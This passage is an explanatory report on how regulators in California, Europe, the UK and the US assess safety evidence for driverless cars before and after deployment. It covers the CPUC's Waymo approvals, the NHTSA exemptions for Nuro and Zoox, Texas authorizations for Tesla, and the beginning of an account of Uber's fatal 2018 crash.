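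The choice of model driver can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in front of a car travelling at 30 mph. A model driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop. One who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 33 metres. An ADS that needs 28 metres is worse than the first driver and better than the second, and a company could describe either model driver as competent and careful.

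In comments to the US regulator NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) accepted the comparison with a human driver as a general concept but argued that it was insufficient without objective criteria. Manufacturers would need such criteria to certify compliance, and NHTSA would need them to check it.

The guidance is defensible, since a single reaction time would not suit every conflict. Authorities could still compare companies if they published a few reference drivers for common situations and required every company to report its results against them, in addition to anything else it included.

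### Which countries will apply the rules, and when?

No country is yet bound to approve cars under Regulation 185. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, parties to the 1958 agreement have six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. It will then apply to every party except those that have objected or said they do not intend to apply it yet. This timetable is longer than the one UN News gave in June, when it reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month.

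The parties include the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia, although Australia does not issue type approvals. In the EU, UN regulations become either requirements for type approval or alternatives to the EU's own rules (European Commission, 2025).

The Global Technical Regulation has no common starting date. Each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of it, and a country that decides it cannot must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China's representative told the drafting body that the national regulation there builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

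The United States supported the text but will probably not turn it into law, and Sidley considers that outcome almost certain. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a rule that requires each company to make its own argument is neither. NHTSA may instead recommend safety cases, which would continue the federal practice of voluntary self-assessment. In July 2026, it opened a year-long consultation on topics for new guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and safety management systems among the possible chapters.

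### The EU and the United Kingdom

The EU already had a system of this kind. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles sets performance requirements and tests, and manufacturers must also submit documents showing that the automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users throughout its lifetime. The regulation also requires a safety management system.

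As adopted in 2022, the EU regulation covered only vehicles produced in small numbers. It also let member states decide whether and where these vehicles could operate, so a robotaxi company needed approval for its car and permission for its service. Similarly, in California, different agencies approve the vehicle and the passenger service.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each vehicle must have an authorised company that remains responsible for how it drives. If nobody in the car is expected to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act leaves most of the detail about evidence to later regulations. In 2025, the government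 said it aimed to have pilots of passenger services from spring 2026 and the full system in effect in the second half of 2027.

The British Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold certain safety information or give false information. California's applicants sign their certifications under penalty of perjury, but the British duty not to withhold information deals more directly with omissions. A safety case can mislead without containing a false statement if it leaves out a test that went badly.

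| Place | Who examines the safety argument before deployment | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | The DMV, which may consult outside experts | In force since April 2026 |
| European Union | A national approval authority | Own rules in force since 2022 |
| United Kingdom | The government, under the 2024 Act | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Countries applying UN Regulation 185 | The authority granting approval | Late January 2027 at the earliest |
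| United States, federal | Nobody, unless the vehicle needs an exemption | Guidance under consultation |

### Can a regulator find the weak point?

People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised safety cases for encouraging this, and argues that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

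The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Its manufacturer had drawn up the safety case only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that it had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the independent adviser had not checked their work properly.

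Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Requiring companies to list the strongest doubts about each claim, as in the small example above, serves the same purpose. This works only if someone without a stake in the launch helps choose the doubts.

A safety case needs reviewers with enough skill and access to check it. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It suggested that the agency either direct an assessment or require the company to have independent experts check its system. The risk is greatest at the federal level, because manufacturers self-certify there.

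California's DMV reads a description before it issues a permit. Its rule says the review "may" involve outside experts but doesn't require them, and the DMV defended its power to hire them by citing a state law that encourages it to consult experts. If officials see a summary of the pedestrian tests, they can ask whether any of the dummies were child-sized. They are less likely to discover that the company repeated a failed test until the car passed, unless they ask for the full results. The quality of the review therefore depends on how often the DMV asks for more information and how well its staff know what to ask for.

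Under Regulation 185, a weak review in one country could affect many others, because they will recognise its approvals. The regulation therefore sets competence requirements for authorities. Switzerland asked whether these applied to authorities that merely receive another country's approval, and the British representative replied that they applied only to authorities that grant approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This means that countries don't all have to hire their own specialists, but it gives companies a reason to apply wherever the authority is least demanding.

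Secrecy makes safety cases harder to check. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their designs, and a full list of a car's weaknesses could help an attacker. But a company could publish its main claims, the type of evidence for each and the doubts it considered most serious without revealing its software. Outside engineers could then point out a missing hazard, the kind of error people inside a company are most likely to overlook.

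No regulator is publicly known to have refused a driverless car because of its safety case. California's requirement is only a few months old, so the lack of refusals is weak evidence of how strict the DMV will be. A company with a weak argument may also revise or withdraw its application before the DMV decides, and the public might never hear about it. The DMV has extended its grounds for refusing testing permits to cover applications to modify them, reasoning that a change in the technology or the ODD (the conditions the car is designed to drive in) can create new risks.

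## What did California accept when it allowed paid driverless rides in San Francisco?

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. It accepted a complete application and a reasonable plan for protecting passengers. Neither company had to show that its cars crashed less often than human drivers.

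City officials objected, citing hundreds of incidents and an estimate that Waymo's cars were involved in more injuries per mile than average drivers. The CPUC rejected the estimate because it covered too few miles. But the CPUC also cited Waymo's clean driverless record in the company's favour, and that record covered too few miles as well.

### What the vote changed

The commissioners voted 3 to 1, with one absent, according to Fox Business' *San Francisco robotaxi expansion approved by California Public Utilities Commission*. Waymo and Cruise were already carrying passengers. Before the vote, Waymo could give free driverless rides anywhere in the city, or charge for rides with a safety driver aboard, according to a CPUC press release (2023). Cruise could charge for driverless rides in part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

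After the vote, both companies could charge for driverless rides at any hour, which gave them a stronger reason to add cars. The CPUC set no limit on the size of either fleet.

### What Waymo had to file

Waymo applied in December 2022 under rules the CPUC made in 2020. The CPUC's *Resolution Approving Waymo LLC’s Application* (2023) lists the main requirements besides an ordinary charter carrier's permit.

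| Document | What it had to show |
|---|---|
| DMV deployment permit | The DMV had approved the cars for public use within a stated operational design domain (ODD) |
| 30-day attestation | At least one car representative of the fleet had operated on California roads for 30 days since the DMV issued that permit |
| Passenger notice plan | How passengers would learn that the car had no driver, and how they could accept or decline the ride |
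| Passenger Safety Plan | How the company would reduce the risks to passengers |

One car was enough for the attestation, and the CPUC mentioned no minimum distance and no limit on what could go wrong during the 30 days.

The Passenger Safety Plan mattered most. In it, Waymo had to explain how passengers would find the right car, get in and out safely, contact the company during a ride and make complaints. The plan also had to cover dangerous situations, such as a hostile person outside the car, and show that Waymo's measures would work for disabled passengers. Waymo described procedures for unplanned stops and a roof display that warns other road users when someone is getting in or out.

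CPUC staff checked whether the plan covered every required item and whether its methods were reasonable. They did not check it against a performance standard, because the 2020 rules had none. A company could therefore pass with a reasonable procedure for moving a car out of a fire engine's way, no matter how often its cars blocked fire engines.

The CPUC left it to the DMV to assess how well the cars drove, and refused to narrow the area or hours that the DMV had approved. This avoided having two agencies judge the same technology. But the DMV doesn't have to explain its approvals, so the public couldn't read why it thought the car drove safely, even though the CPUC published its reasons for smaller matters, such as why it liked Waymo's roof display.

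### The city's record of blocked streets

In SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), San Francisco's transport agency and two other city bodies told the CPUC they would support a paid Waymo service that grew in stages. They wanted Waymo to start outside the downtown core and outside rush hour, and suggested fleet limits of 100, 200 and then 400 cars. They also wanted the companies to publish data on blocked traffic before each expansion.

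Most of the unplanned stops reported to the city in 2022 involved Cruise. City officials could not tell whether Waymo had fewer because its cars drove better or because they drove less. As of August 2022, the latest month covered by public data, Waymo had not yet tested passenger service in San Francisco without a safety driver.

By May 2023, the city had more reports about Waymo. In its comments on the draft approval, San Francisco (2023) gave these monthly totals for driverless cars:

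| Month in 2023 | Cruise incidents | Waymo incidents |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19 | 5 |
| February | 19 | 10 |
| March | 59 | 34 |
| April | 57 | 30 |

In January, a driverless Waymo car entered a construction site and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working. In April, another blocked a fire engine.

When it later applied for a rehearing, San Francisco (2023) said that by August firefighters had filed 55 written reports of driverless cars interfering with their work, and that the city had logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds in the year to June. Both totals cover Waymo and Cruise together.

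Three days before the vote, the CPUC held a meeting about emergency services. Waymo said it had sent staff to retrieve stranded cars 58 times and had taken an average of ten minutes to resolve each case. The city's fire chief said a fire can double in size in one minute.

The CPUC agreed that these incidents were hazardous, but called the city's reports "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its conclusions. This was a fair criticism of the monthly totals. Waymo was expanding its driverless service in early 2023, and the city didn't have the mileage data to convert the totals into rates. Press coverage may also have made people more likely to report a stopped car.

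It was a weaker answer to the firefighters' reports. A fire crew's written account is good evidence that a driverless car can obstruct an emergency response, but it doesn't show how often this happens. To learn that, the CPUC would have needed the companies to report every such event, which it had not asked them to do. It had begun work on new reporting rules in May 2023 but voted without waiting for the results.

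The CPUC also said that cities could enforce traffic law themselves. San Francisco had already pointed out that police had no way to ticket a driverless car for a moving violation. The police notices in California's 2026 rules partly fill this gap.

### The city's injury rate

City officials also compared Waymo's record with the national average. From June to November 2022, Waymo reported up to 1.92 million miles and two crashes with injuries in autonomous mode. The city calculated this as 104 injuries per 100 million miles, or 1.3 times the national rate of 80. It called the analysis preliminary and urged the CPUC to have experts improve it.

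The CPUC replied that the analysis lacked "sufficient rigor and nuance", and it was right about the sample size. At the national rate, the expected number of injuries over 1.92 million miles is about 1.5. If injuries occurred independently, there would be two or more about 45 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 13 to 376 injuries per 100 million miles, so its cars could have been much safer or much more dangerous than the average driver.

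The CPUC also objected that the national average covers all kinds of roads, including rural ones, while Waymo's crashes happened in a dense city. But some of the city's other choices favoured Waymo. The city may have counted some miles twice, and it compared the number of Waymo crashes with the number of people injured in human crashes, although one crash can injure several people.

Finally, the CPUC looked at how the two crashes happened. In one, a car hit a stationary Waymo car from behind, and the safety driver reported back pain. In the other, two people in another car claimed a merging Waymo car had caused them to collide with a pickup truck. Waymo said it knew of no contact between any of the vehicles. These details help to judge who was responsible, but they came from Waymo, and the CPUC did not adjust the human average for fault.

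The CPUC gave nearly the same answer about Cruise, although the numbers were different. According to its *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023), the city's analysis covered about 790,000 miles and appeared to rest on four injury crashes. At the national rate, four or more injuries over that distance would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, so luck alone was unlikely to explain them.

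A difference in how crashes are counted might explain more. National statistics would probably have left out two of the four crashes, because nobody called the police after them. At the national rate, two or more injuries would occur about 13 per cent of the time. The CPUC noted that three of the four cars had a safety driver aboard, but it did not calculate how likely it was that the total was due to chance.

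### The CPUC's evidence for a good record

The CPUC wrote that Waymo had a "good safety record". It relied on federal crash reports up to mid-March 2023, which showed no injury collisions involving driverless Waymo cars in California. City officials pointed to four injury crashes, but each car had a safety driver aboard.

If we leave out crashes with a safety driver aboard, we must also leave out the miles driven with one. The CPUC did not say how many driverless miles remained, and the city's total of 1.92 million included miles with and without a safety driver. Even if Waymo had driven all 1.92 million without a safety driver and without an injury, the upper bound on its injury rate would be about 156 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the national average. An average driver would have about a one-in-five chance of driving that far without an injury. Waymo would have needed about 3.75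 million injury-free driverless miles to show that its rate was no higher than the national average.

The CPUC was therefore stricter with the city's statistics than with its own. Its one good defence is that the approval did not depend on Waymo's crash record. Under the 2020 rules, Waymo was entitled to a permit if its application was complete and its plan was reasonable. But the CPUC could have granted the permit on that basis without calling the record good, or published the mileage and let readers judge.

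Later crash studies support the CPUC's view of Waymo, but the CPUC used the same words about Cruise, whose permits the DMV suspended later that year. The CPUC also wrote that none of Cruise's reported incidents had caused bodily harm, although its appendix includes a driverless crash in June 2022 after which people from both cars were treated for injuries described as minor. The CPUC may have meant only the five collisions under Cruise's deployment permit.

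### Why one commissioner dissented

The three commissioners in the majority all said the companies had met the CPUC's requirements. One, John Reynolds, acknowledged in the CPUC press release that "we do not yet have the data" to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Another, Darcie Houck, asked staff to report back in three months with options for limiting the number of cars if they blocked traffic, and especially emergency crews, more often.

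Genevieve Shiroma voted against allowing the rides. In remarks quoted by San Francisco, she rejected the claim that the city's reports were too weak to affect the decision and called the finding of a good safety record "short-sighted". She wanted to delay the vote until the CPUC had a better explanation for the incidents.

The majority's approach was more predictable for the companies, which had applied eight months earlier under published rules. Shiroma's approach would have let the CPUC respond to a problem that was not foreseen when those rules were written. A temporary limit on fleet size might have addressed both concerns, since the companies could have started charging for rides while the CPUC collected the missing data.

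Outsiders had little chance of producing better figures because the companies had claimed confidentiality for much of the data they gave the CPUC. The Los Angeles Times (2023) also reported that in 2021, after someone requested Waymo's crash data, the DMV invited the company to seek a court order blocking the release of full crash reports.

### What the court upheld

San Francisco challenged Waymo's permit in the California Court of Appeal. At a hearing in November 2024, the city argued that "there are no guardrails" (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*). The court ruled for the CPUC on 14 January 2025.

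The city had argued that the CPUC looked only at passengers and neglected the wider public. According to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, the court found it reasonable for the CPUC to focus on passengers and rely on the DMV, which knew far more about the technology. Nobody had challenged the 2020 rules that divided the work this way, and the CPUC did not have to reconsider them when Waymo applied.

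The city also objected that the CPUC had used a simplified review without an evidentiary hearing. The court let the CPUC choose its procedure because the 2020 rules had provided for this one.

Finally, the city argued that the CPUC lacked "substantial evidence" for its findings. A court applying this test does not reweigh the evidence in the record. As Perkins Coie describes the ruling, a court would overturn the CPUC only if "no reasonable person could reach the conclusions it did".

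The court upheld the finding that Waymo had a good safety record, noting that its driverless cars had been in few incidents and that these were fairly minor. It also held that isolated traffic violations did not disqualify Waymo, because the CPUC denies or revokes permits only for repeated or egregious ones. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025) reports that the court rejected the city's injury rate as an "extrapolated number" based on limited data.

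The court did not establish that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers. A reasonable person could have drawn a different conclusion from the same record. If the CPUC had limited Waymo to 100 cars because of the firefighters' reports, and Waymo had sued, a court might well have upheld that decision too.

The CPUC settled the most important question about evidence in 2020, when it chose not to set performance targets. According to San Francisco, no driverless cars were operating on its streets then, so city officials had no incidents to cite. By the time they had hundreds of incidents, they were objecting to an application that met the existing rules.

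### Later approvals and reporting rules

On 1 March 2024, CPUC staff approved Waymo's next expansion, to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula, despite five protests (CPUC, 2024). The expansion did not need a vote by the commissioners. The DMV had already approved the larger area, and the CPUC staff approved an updated Passenger Safety Plan.

The CPUC had suspended Waymo's application for up to 120 days for further review just a few days before approving it. Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024) reports that the quick approval made a San Mateo County supervisor suspicious. The CPUC explained that 120 days was the maximum.

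In November 2024, fifteen months after the San Francisco vote, the CPUC adopted new data-reporting requirements for both its pilot and deployment programmes. San Francisco had wanted such rules in place before the companies expanded. More data would make it easier to judge the next dispute, but reporting requirements don't set a limit on how often driverless cars can block fire engines.

The CPUC opened another rulemaking in 2025 to continue this work. In January 2026, SFMTA (2026) told the CPUC that the city was still studying how driverless cars had failed during a power cut the previous month. In August, CPUC staff approved a further expansion of Waymo's service, again based on an updated Passenger Safety Plan (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The expansion covers more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles and adds Sacramento and San Diego, according to Sinkewicz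 (2026) in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*.

The first proposed decision in the California Public Utilities Commission's new rulemaking came out in September 2026. It covers programme requirements and administration, including exemptions from rules written for cars with drivers, the reinstatement of permits, access to airports, and disclosure of the operational design domain (the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself). The commissioners could vote on it from 8 October, but it is unclear whether they have adopted it.

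Adopting the proposal would not by itself set a performance threshold, because it lists no target for crashes or blocked traffic. The next planned decision is about children travelling alone. The CPUC said in 2020 that it might reconsider targets when the industry was more mature, but it has not given a date.

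## What was required where no proof was demanded in advance?

In much of the United States, a company can run driverless cars without first showing anyone how well they drive. The manufacturer declares that the car's equipment meets federal standards. Arizona and Texas also require a signed statement and a plan for police and firefighters, but not test miles, crash rates or a safety case. If the cars then drive badly, the federal government can order a recall and the state can withdraw its permission.

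A car without a steering wheel or pedals needs an exemption because it doesn't meet federal standards. NHTSA examines evidence before granting one, but the formal comparison is mostly about equipment.

### What the manufacturer certifies

Manufacturers may add any feature to a car, as long as the car meets the federal standards and has no defect that poses an unreasonable risk. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) explains that because no standard covers driving ability, a company can fit an automated driving system (ADS) to an ordinary car and certify the car as it would any other.

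Voluntary safety self-assessments do little to fill this gap. They do not support a permit or any other filing, and Covington notes that manufacturers have tended to submit general descriptions of their products. NHTSA neither approves nor comments on the assessments, so a company has little reason to mention a test that went badly.

NHTSA has more power once the cars are on the road. It can investigate a suspected defect, and if it finds one that creates an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must recall the cars. For driving software, a recall usually means sending out an update. NHTSA has to establish that there is an unreasonable risk, whereas in California the company must satisfy the DMV that there is none.

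Regulators can take years to respond to a problem after it appears. San Francisco's firefighters had filed 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with their work by August 2023. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of such interference, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026). The agency called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and threatened enforcement, but it named no company and set no performance standard. It told developers to bring proposed solutions to meetings. Some of the delay is understandable, since fleets were much smaller in 2023.

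### Exemptions for cars without controls

An applicant for an exemption must show that it would serve the public interest and the aims of federal vehicle safety law. It must also meet one of four tests:

- complying would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply
- the exemption would help to develop or evaluate a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard
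- the exemption would help to develop or evaluate a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety
- complying would prevent the company from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies

Nuro applied under the low-emission test in 2018. Its R2X was a small delivery vehicle with no seats and a top speed of 25 mph. Vehicles this slow have to meet only one main standard, which doesn't require a steering wheel. Nuro wanted to leave out the mirrors and the standard windshield, and to keep the backup camera on when the vehicle was not reversing.

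NHTSA compared the R2X with a nearly identical vehicle that met all the requirements. It reasoned that software using cameras and sensors does not need mirrors, and that with nobody aboard, there are no passengers for a windshield to protect and no driver for a camera image to distract. It concluded that the exempt vehicle would be at least as safe as the compliant one.

This comparison cannot show whether the ADS drives well, because both vehicles have the same ADS. If the software failed to detect one pedestrian in ten, it would do so with or without mirrors, so the exemption would not make the vehicle less safe. NHTSA wrote that it had no basis to believe that the ADS posed an unreasonable risk, which is a much weaker finding than that the system drives safely.

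NHTSA attached conditions that would last for the vehicles' useful life, and breaking them could end the exemption. The conditions included safety reports, regular meetings with the agency and outreach to the communities where the vehicles would run, according to Ratchet+Wrench (2020).

### Zoox's route to approval

In 2022, Zoox originally certified its robotaxi without an exemption, although the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an investigation after public material suggested the vehicle did not comply, and an inspection found "multiple noncompliances", according to InsideEVs. Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards.

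NHTSA closed the investigation in 2025, when it granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations. Just Auto reports that Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met all federal standards. The case exposed a weakness of self-certification even for equipment, since the missing controls were visible in a photograph. A fault in the driving software would be much harder to spot.

Zoox applied for a commercial exemption in August 2025, arguing that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied. *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (Federal Register, 2026) shows that the application also described what the ADS could do and how the service would run. NHTSA then asked for more information about the vehicle's design, the ADS and operations. Outsiders can read only redacted versions of the application and Zoox's answers.

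NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption for two years, starting 31 July 2026. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but may not sell them to the public.

| Company | Equipment covered by the exemption | How NHTSA dealt with driving |
|---|---|---|
| Nuro, 2020 | Mirrors, windshield, backup camera | Reporting and other conditions after approval |
| Zoox, 2026 | Parts of eight standards, covering defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, interior impact, glass and crash protection | Questions before approval, then reporting conditions and "Operational Authorizations" |

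Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Reuters he was confident that the Zoox vehicle's equipment exceeded the performance required of a compliant car, but added that "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately" (Roy, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*). Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can adjust the conditions of the approval according to how the vehicles behave.

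The Operational Authorizations give NHTSA continuing control over Zoox's service, somewhat like a state permit. A Waymo car with an unused steering wheel doesn't need such an authorization. The missing equipment, rather than the missing driver, therefore triggers this extra federal scrutiny.

### What Arizona and Texas ask for

Arizona set out its requirements in a 2018 executive order and put them into law in 2021. Before running a car with no human driver, a company must give the state a plan explaining how police should deal with the car. It must also sign a statement that the car complies with federal law, can obey traffic laws, will reach a safe state if the automated driving system fails, and meets the state's registration and insurance rules. The company does not have to file test results to support these claims.

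Until recently, Texas required even less. A company could operate a driverless car without state authorization if the car could obey traffic laws, complied with federal law, carried a recording device, and was registered and insured.

The Texas legislature changed this in 2025. The new law took effect that September, but companies did not need an authorization until 28 May 2026, after state agencies had written the rules. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, published by the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, lists six things that an applicant must acknowledge in writing about its vehicle:

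- it can obey traffic laws
- it has a recording device
- its ADS complies with federal law
- it can bring itself to a safe state if the ADS fails
- it has a valid registration and title
- it has the liability cover that the law requires

The applicant also certifies that it has given the state police a plan for emergency services. The authorization is free and does not expire.

In the Texas application, only the statements about traffic laws and failure of the automated driving system deal directly with how the car drives, and applicants don't have to submit evidence for either. The statement about federal law adds little, because no federal standard covers driving ability.

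### Tesla's service in Austin

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. Several Democratic state legislators had asked it to wait until the new law took effect in September, but the old law did not require it to. Tesla also did not need a federal exemption, because the Model Y cars it used have ordinary controls. The service ran for about eleven months before Texas required an authorization.

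| What Tesla provided | Recipient | What the recipient could check |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and insurance | State of Texas | Whether the records were valid |
| Plan for emergency services | Texas Department of Public Safety | Whether the instructions were clear and complete |
| Written statement, for the 2026 authorization | TxDMV | Whether the form was complete, but not how well the cars drove |
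| Crash reports under the federal order | NHTSA | What happened in each crash, but not the crash rate |
| Answers to questions about the service | NHTSA | Whatever Tesla disclosed, in answers it asked NHTSA to keep confidential |

The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 plans, including Tesla's. EVMagz reported that state records showed Tesla as authorized on 28 May 2026, the first day of enforcement. An official could check such a form quickly because it contains no safety data to evaluate.

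Tesla later added the Cybercab, which is designed without a steering wheel or pedals. In Texas, an authorized company can add vehicles to its list itself. In California, a company must drive 25,000 test miles before adding a new make or model of light vehicle to a driverless testing permit.

NHTSA is investigating Tesla's deployment of the Cybercab without an exemption from federal safety standards. Bode (2026) reports in *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* that Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, took the investigation as a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla". But the investigation concerns the car's equipment, and adding a brake pedal and a steering wheel could bring the Cybercab up to the standards without making it drive any better.

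Texas can also act after a problem appears. Police can enforce traffic law against driverless cars, and the public can send complaints to TxDMV. The department may suspend or restrict an authorization if a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. TxDMV warns that it is unlikely to act on less serious cases. A car that repeatedly blocks traffic might therefore stay on the road, unless the blockage was likely to cause serious injury, for example by delaying an ambulance.

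The company first gets notice and time to correct the problem. If it does not certify that it has corrected it, the department issues a decision, which the company can appeal. The state must hold a hearing within 60 days of the department's request, or the company immediately gets its authorization back.

### Proposals for a national rule

As of December 2026, no federal rule requires a safety case for driverless cars. The Department of Transportation published a national strategy in September, but Holland & Knight (2026) points out that it creates no binding obligations.

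NHTSA is working on driving standards instead. According to Claims Journal, it wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A test might check whether a car slows for a construction zone, for instance. Morrison wants objective standards, so that manufacturers can know for certain whether their vehicles pass. Manufacturers would then have a clearer target than "unreasonable risk", but they would presumably still certify their own results.

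The timetable looks optimistic. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the standards. If the project runs for the full three years, it will end after Trump's term does.

NHTSA is meanwhile rewriting equipment rules that assume a human driver, including the brake pedal requirement. It expects that companies may then no longer need individual exemptions. Removing the pedal requirement is sensible, but it could also end the process through which NHTSA questioned Zoox about its ADS before commercial deployment. If the new equipment rules come before the driving standards, the federal government will examine less evidence in advance than it does now.

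The main proposal for a national safety case is the SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026. It would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for each version of an ADS before selling it, and the government to issue detailed rules by 30 September 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. Depending on how the rules defined a version, the safety case requirement could cover major software updates, for which California does not require new test miles.

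An earlier draft would have let manufacturers certify their own safety cases. Smart Cities Dive reported that the draft would also have barred states from regulating vehicles with a safety case on file, possibly with an exception for vehicles already in use. Such a law would require more paperwork from a company in Texas, but it could weaken California's review by letting companies approve their own safety arguments instead of having the DMV evaluate them.

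A House subcommittee considered the bill on 10 February, and Congress Docket's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* listed no later action as of June. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has instead asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems, national data sharing, higher limits on deployment, and a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. Fischer describes a separate bill from Representative Kevin Mullin that would require minimum standards for how driverless cars behave around emergency crews. None of these proposals appears to have become law by December 2026.

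### Is it better to wait for proof?

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the car and technology industries present automated vehicles as a way to make roads safer soon, while safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation first. Either position can be reasonable, depending on how likely the cars are to be safe and how quickly regulators would notice if they were not.

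Suppose a robotaxi service would replace 100 million miles of human driving in its first year. At the rate in the IIHS study (1.49 police-reported injury crashes per million miles), human drivers would have about 149 injury crashes over that distance. If the robotaxis had 80 per cent fewer, waiting a year for proof would mean about 119 injury crashes that could have been avoided. If they had twice as many as human drivers, allowing them would cause about 149 extra.

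A regulator that wanted the fewest injury crashes but could not intervene during the year should allow the service only if it thought the safer outcome at least 56 per cent likely. If it could detect a dangerous fleet and stop it after 25 million miles, the extra crashes would fall to about 37, and the required likelihood to 24 per cent. Recalls and suspensions can therefore justify an earlier launch if they work quickly.

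A regulator should be able to detect the dangerous fleet in this example. After 25 million miles, the fleet would have had about 75 injury crashes, compared with 37 for human drivers over the same distance, and that gap is far too large to be chance. But the regulator can make this comparison only if it knows the mileage, and regulators don't ask for it in either the federal crash-reporting order or the Texas application.

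The other objection is that pedestrians and other drivers, unlike robotaxi passengers, did not choose to take the risk. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, and it can compensate the injured, but only if the company can pay. California requires proof that a company can pay $5 million in damages before it issues a testing permit, while Texas accepts the ordinary legal minimum coverage for the vehicle's type and use.

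### Are the outcomes worse in permissive states?

There is no good evidence on whether Arizona's lighter requirements made driverless cars less safe. In the IIHS study, Waymo crashed slightly less often per mile in Phoenix than in Los Angeles, and clearly less often than in San Francisco. But these crashes all involve one company, which had also met California's requirements. If those requirements made Waymo more careful, Arizona would have benefited too, since Waymo presumably uses much the same software and procedures in both states.

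The study's figure for Austin is based on two crashes, so it is too uncertain to help. Tesla's record would be more informative about permissive rules, because Tesla launched its service in Texas, but the company has not published enough mileage data for a comparison.

Companies also choose where to launch. If those with less evidence of safety prefer states that don't require it, permissive states will have more crashes per mile even if their rules don't change how any company's cars drive. Streets, weather and speeds also differ between states. A fair comparison would follow several companies in both kinds of state, with mileage broken down by road type and software version.

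Texas did not require mileage reports under its old system and does not request them in its new application, so its 2025 law does not provide the before-and-after test it might have.

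## Why were permits suspended, and why were others kept?

Arizona suspended Uber's test programme in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the company failed to tell officials about the dragging. Waymo kept its permits after its cars illegally passed school buses and blocked streets during a power cut, but in November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

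Officials based these decisions on particular incidents rather than crash rates. They were harsher when a company had omitted information or when a fault returned after a supposed fix.

### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. An Uber test car in automated mode, with a safety driver at the wheel, hit and killed her at 39 mph.

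The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 44 mph, the car was then about 110 metres away, and hard braking would have stopped it within about 28 metres. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. It discarded the record of her movements at each change, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

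The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. The engineers had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, because false alarms had caused needless braking. They had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three.

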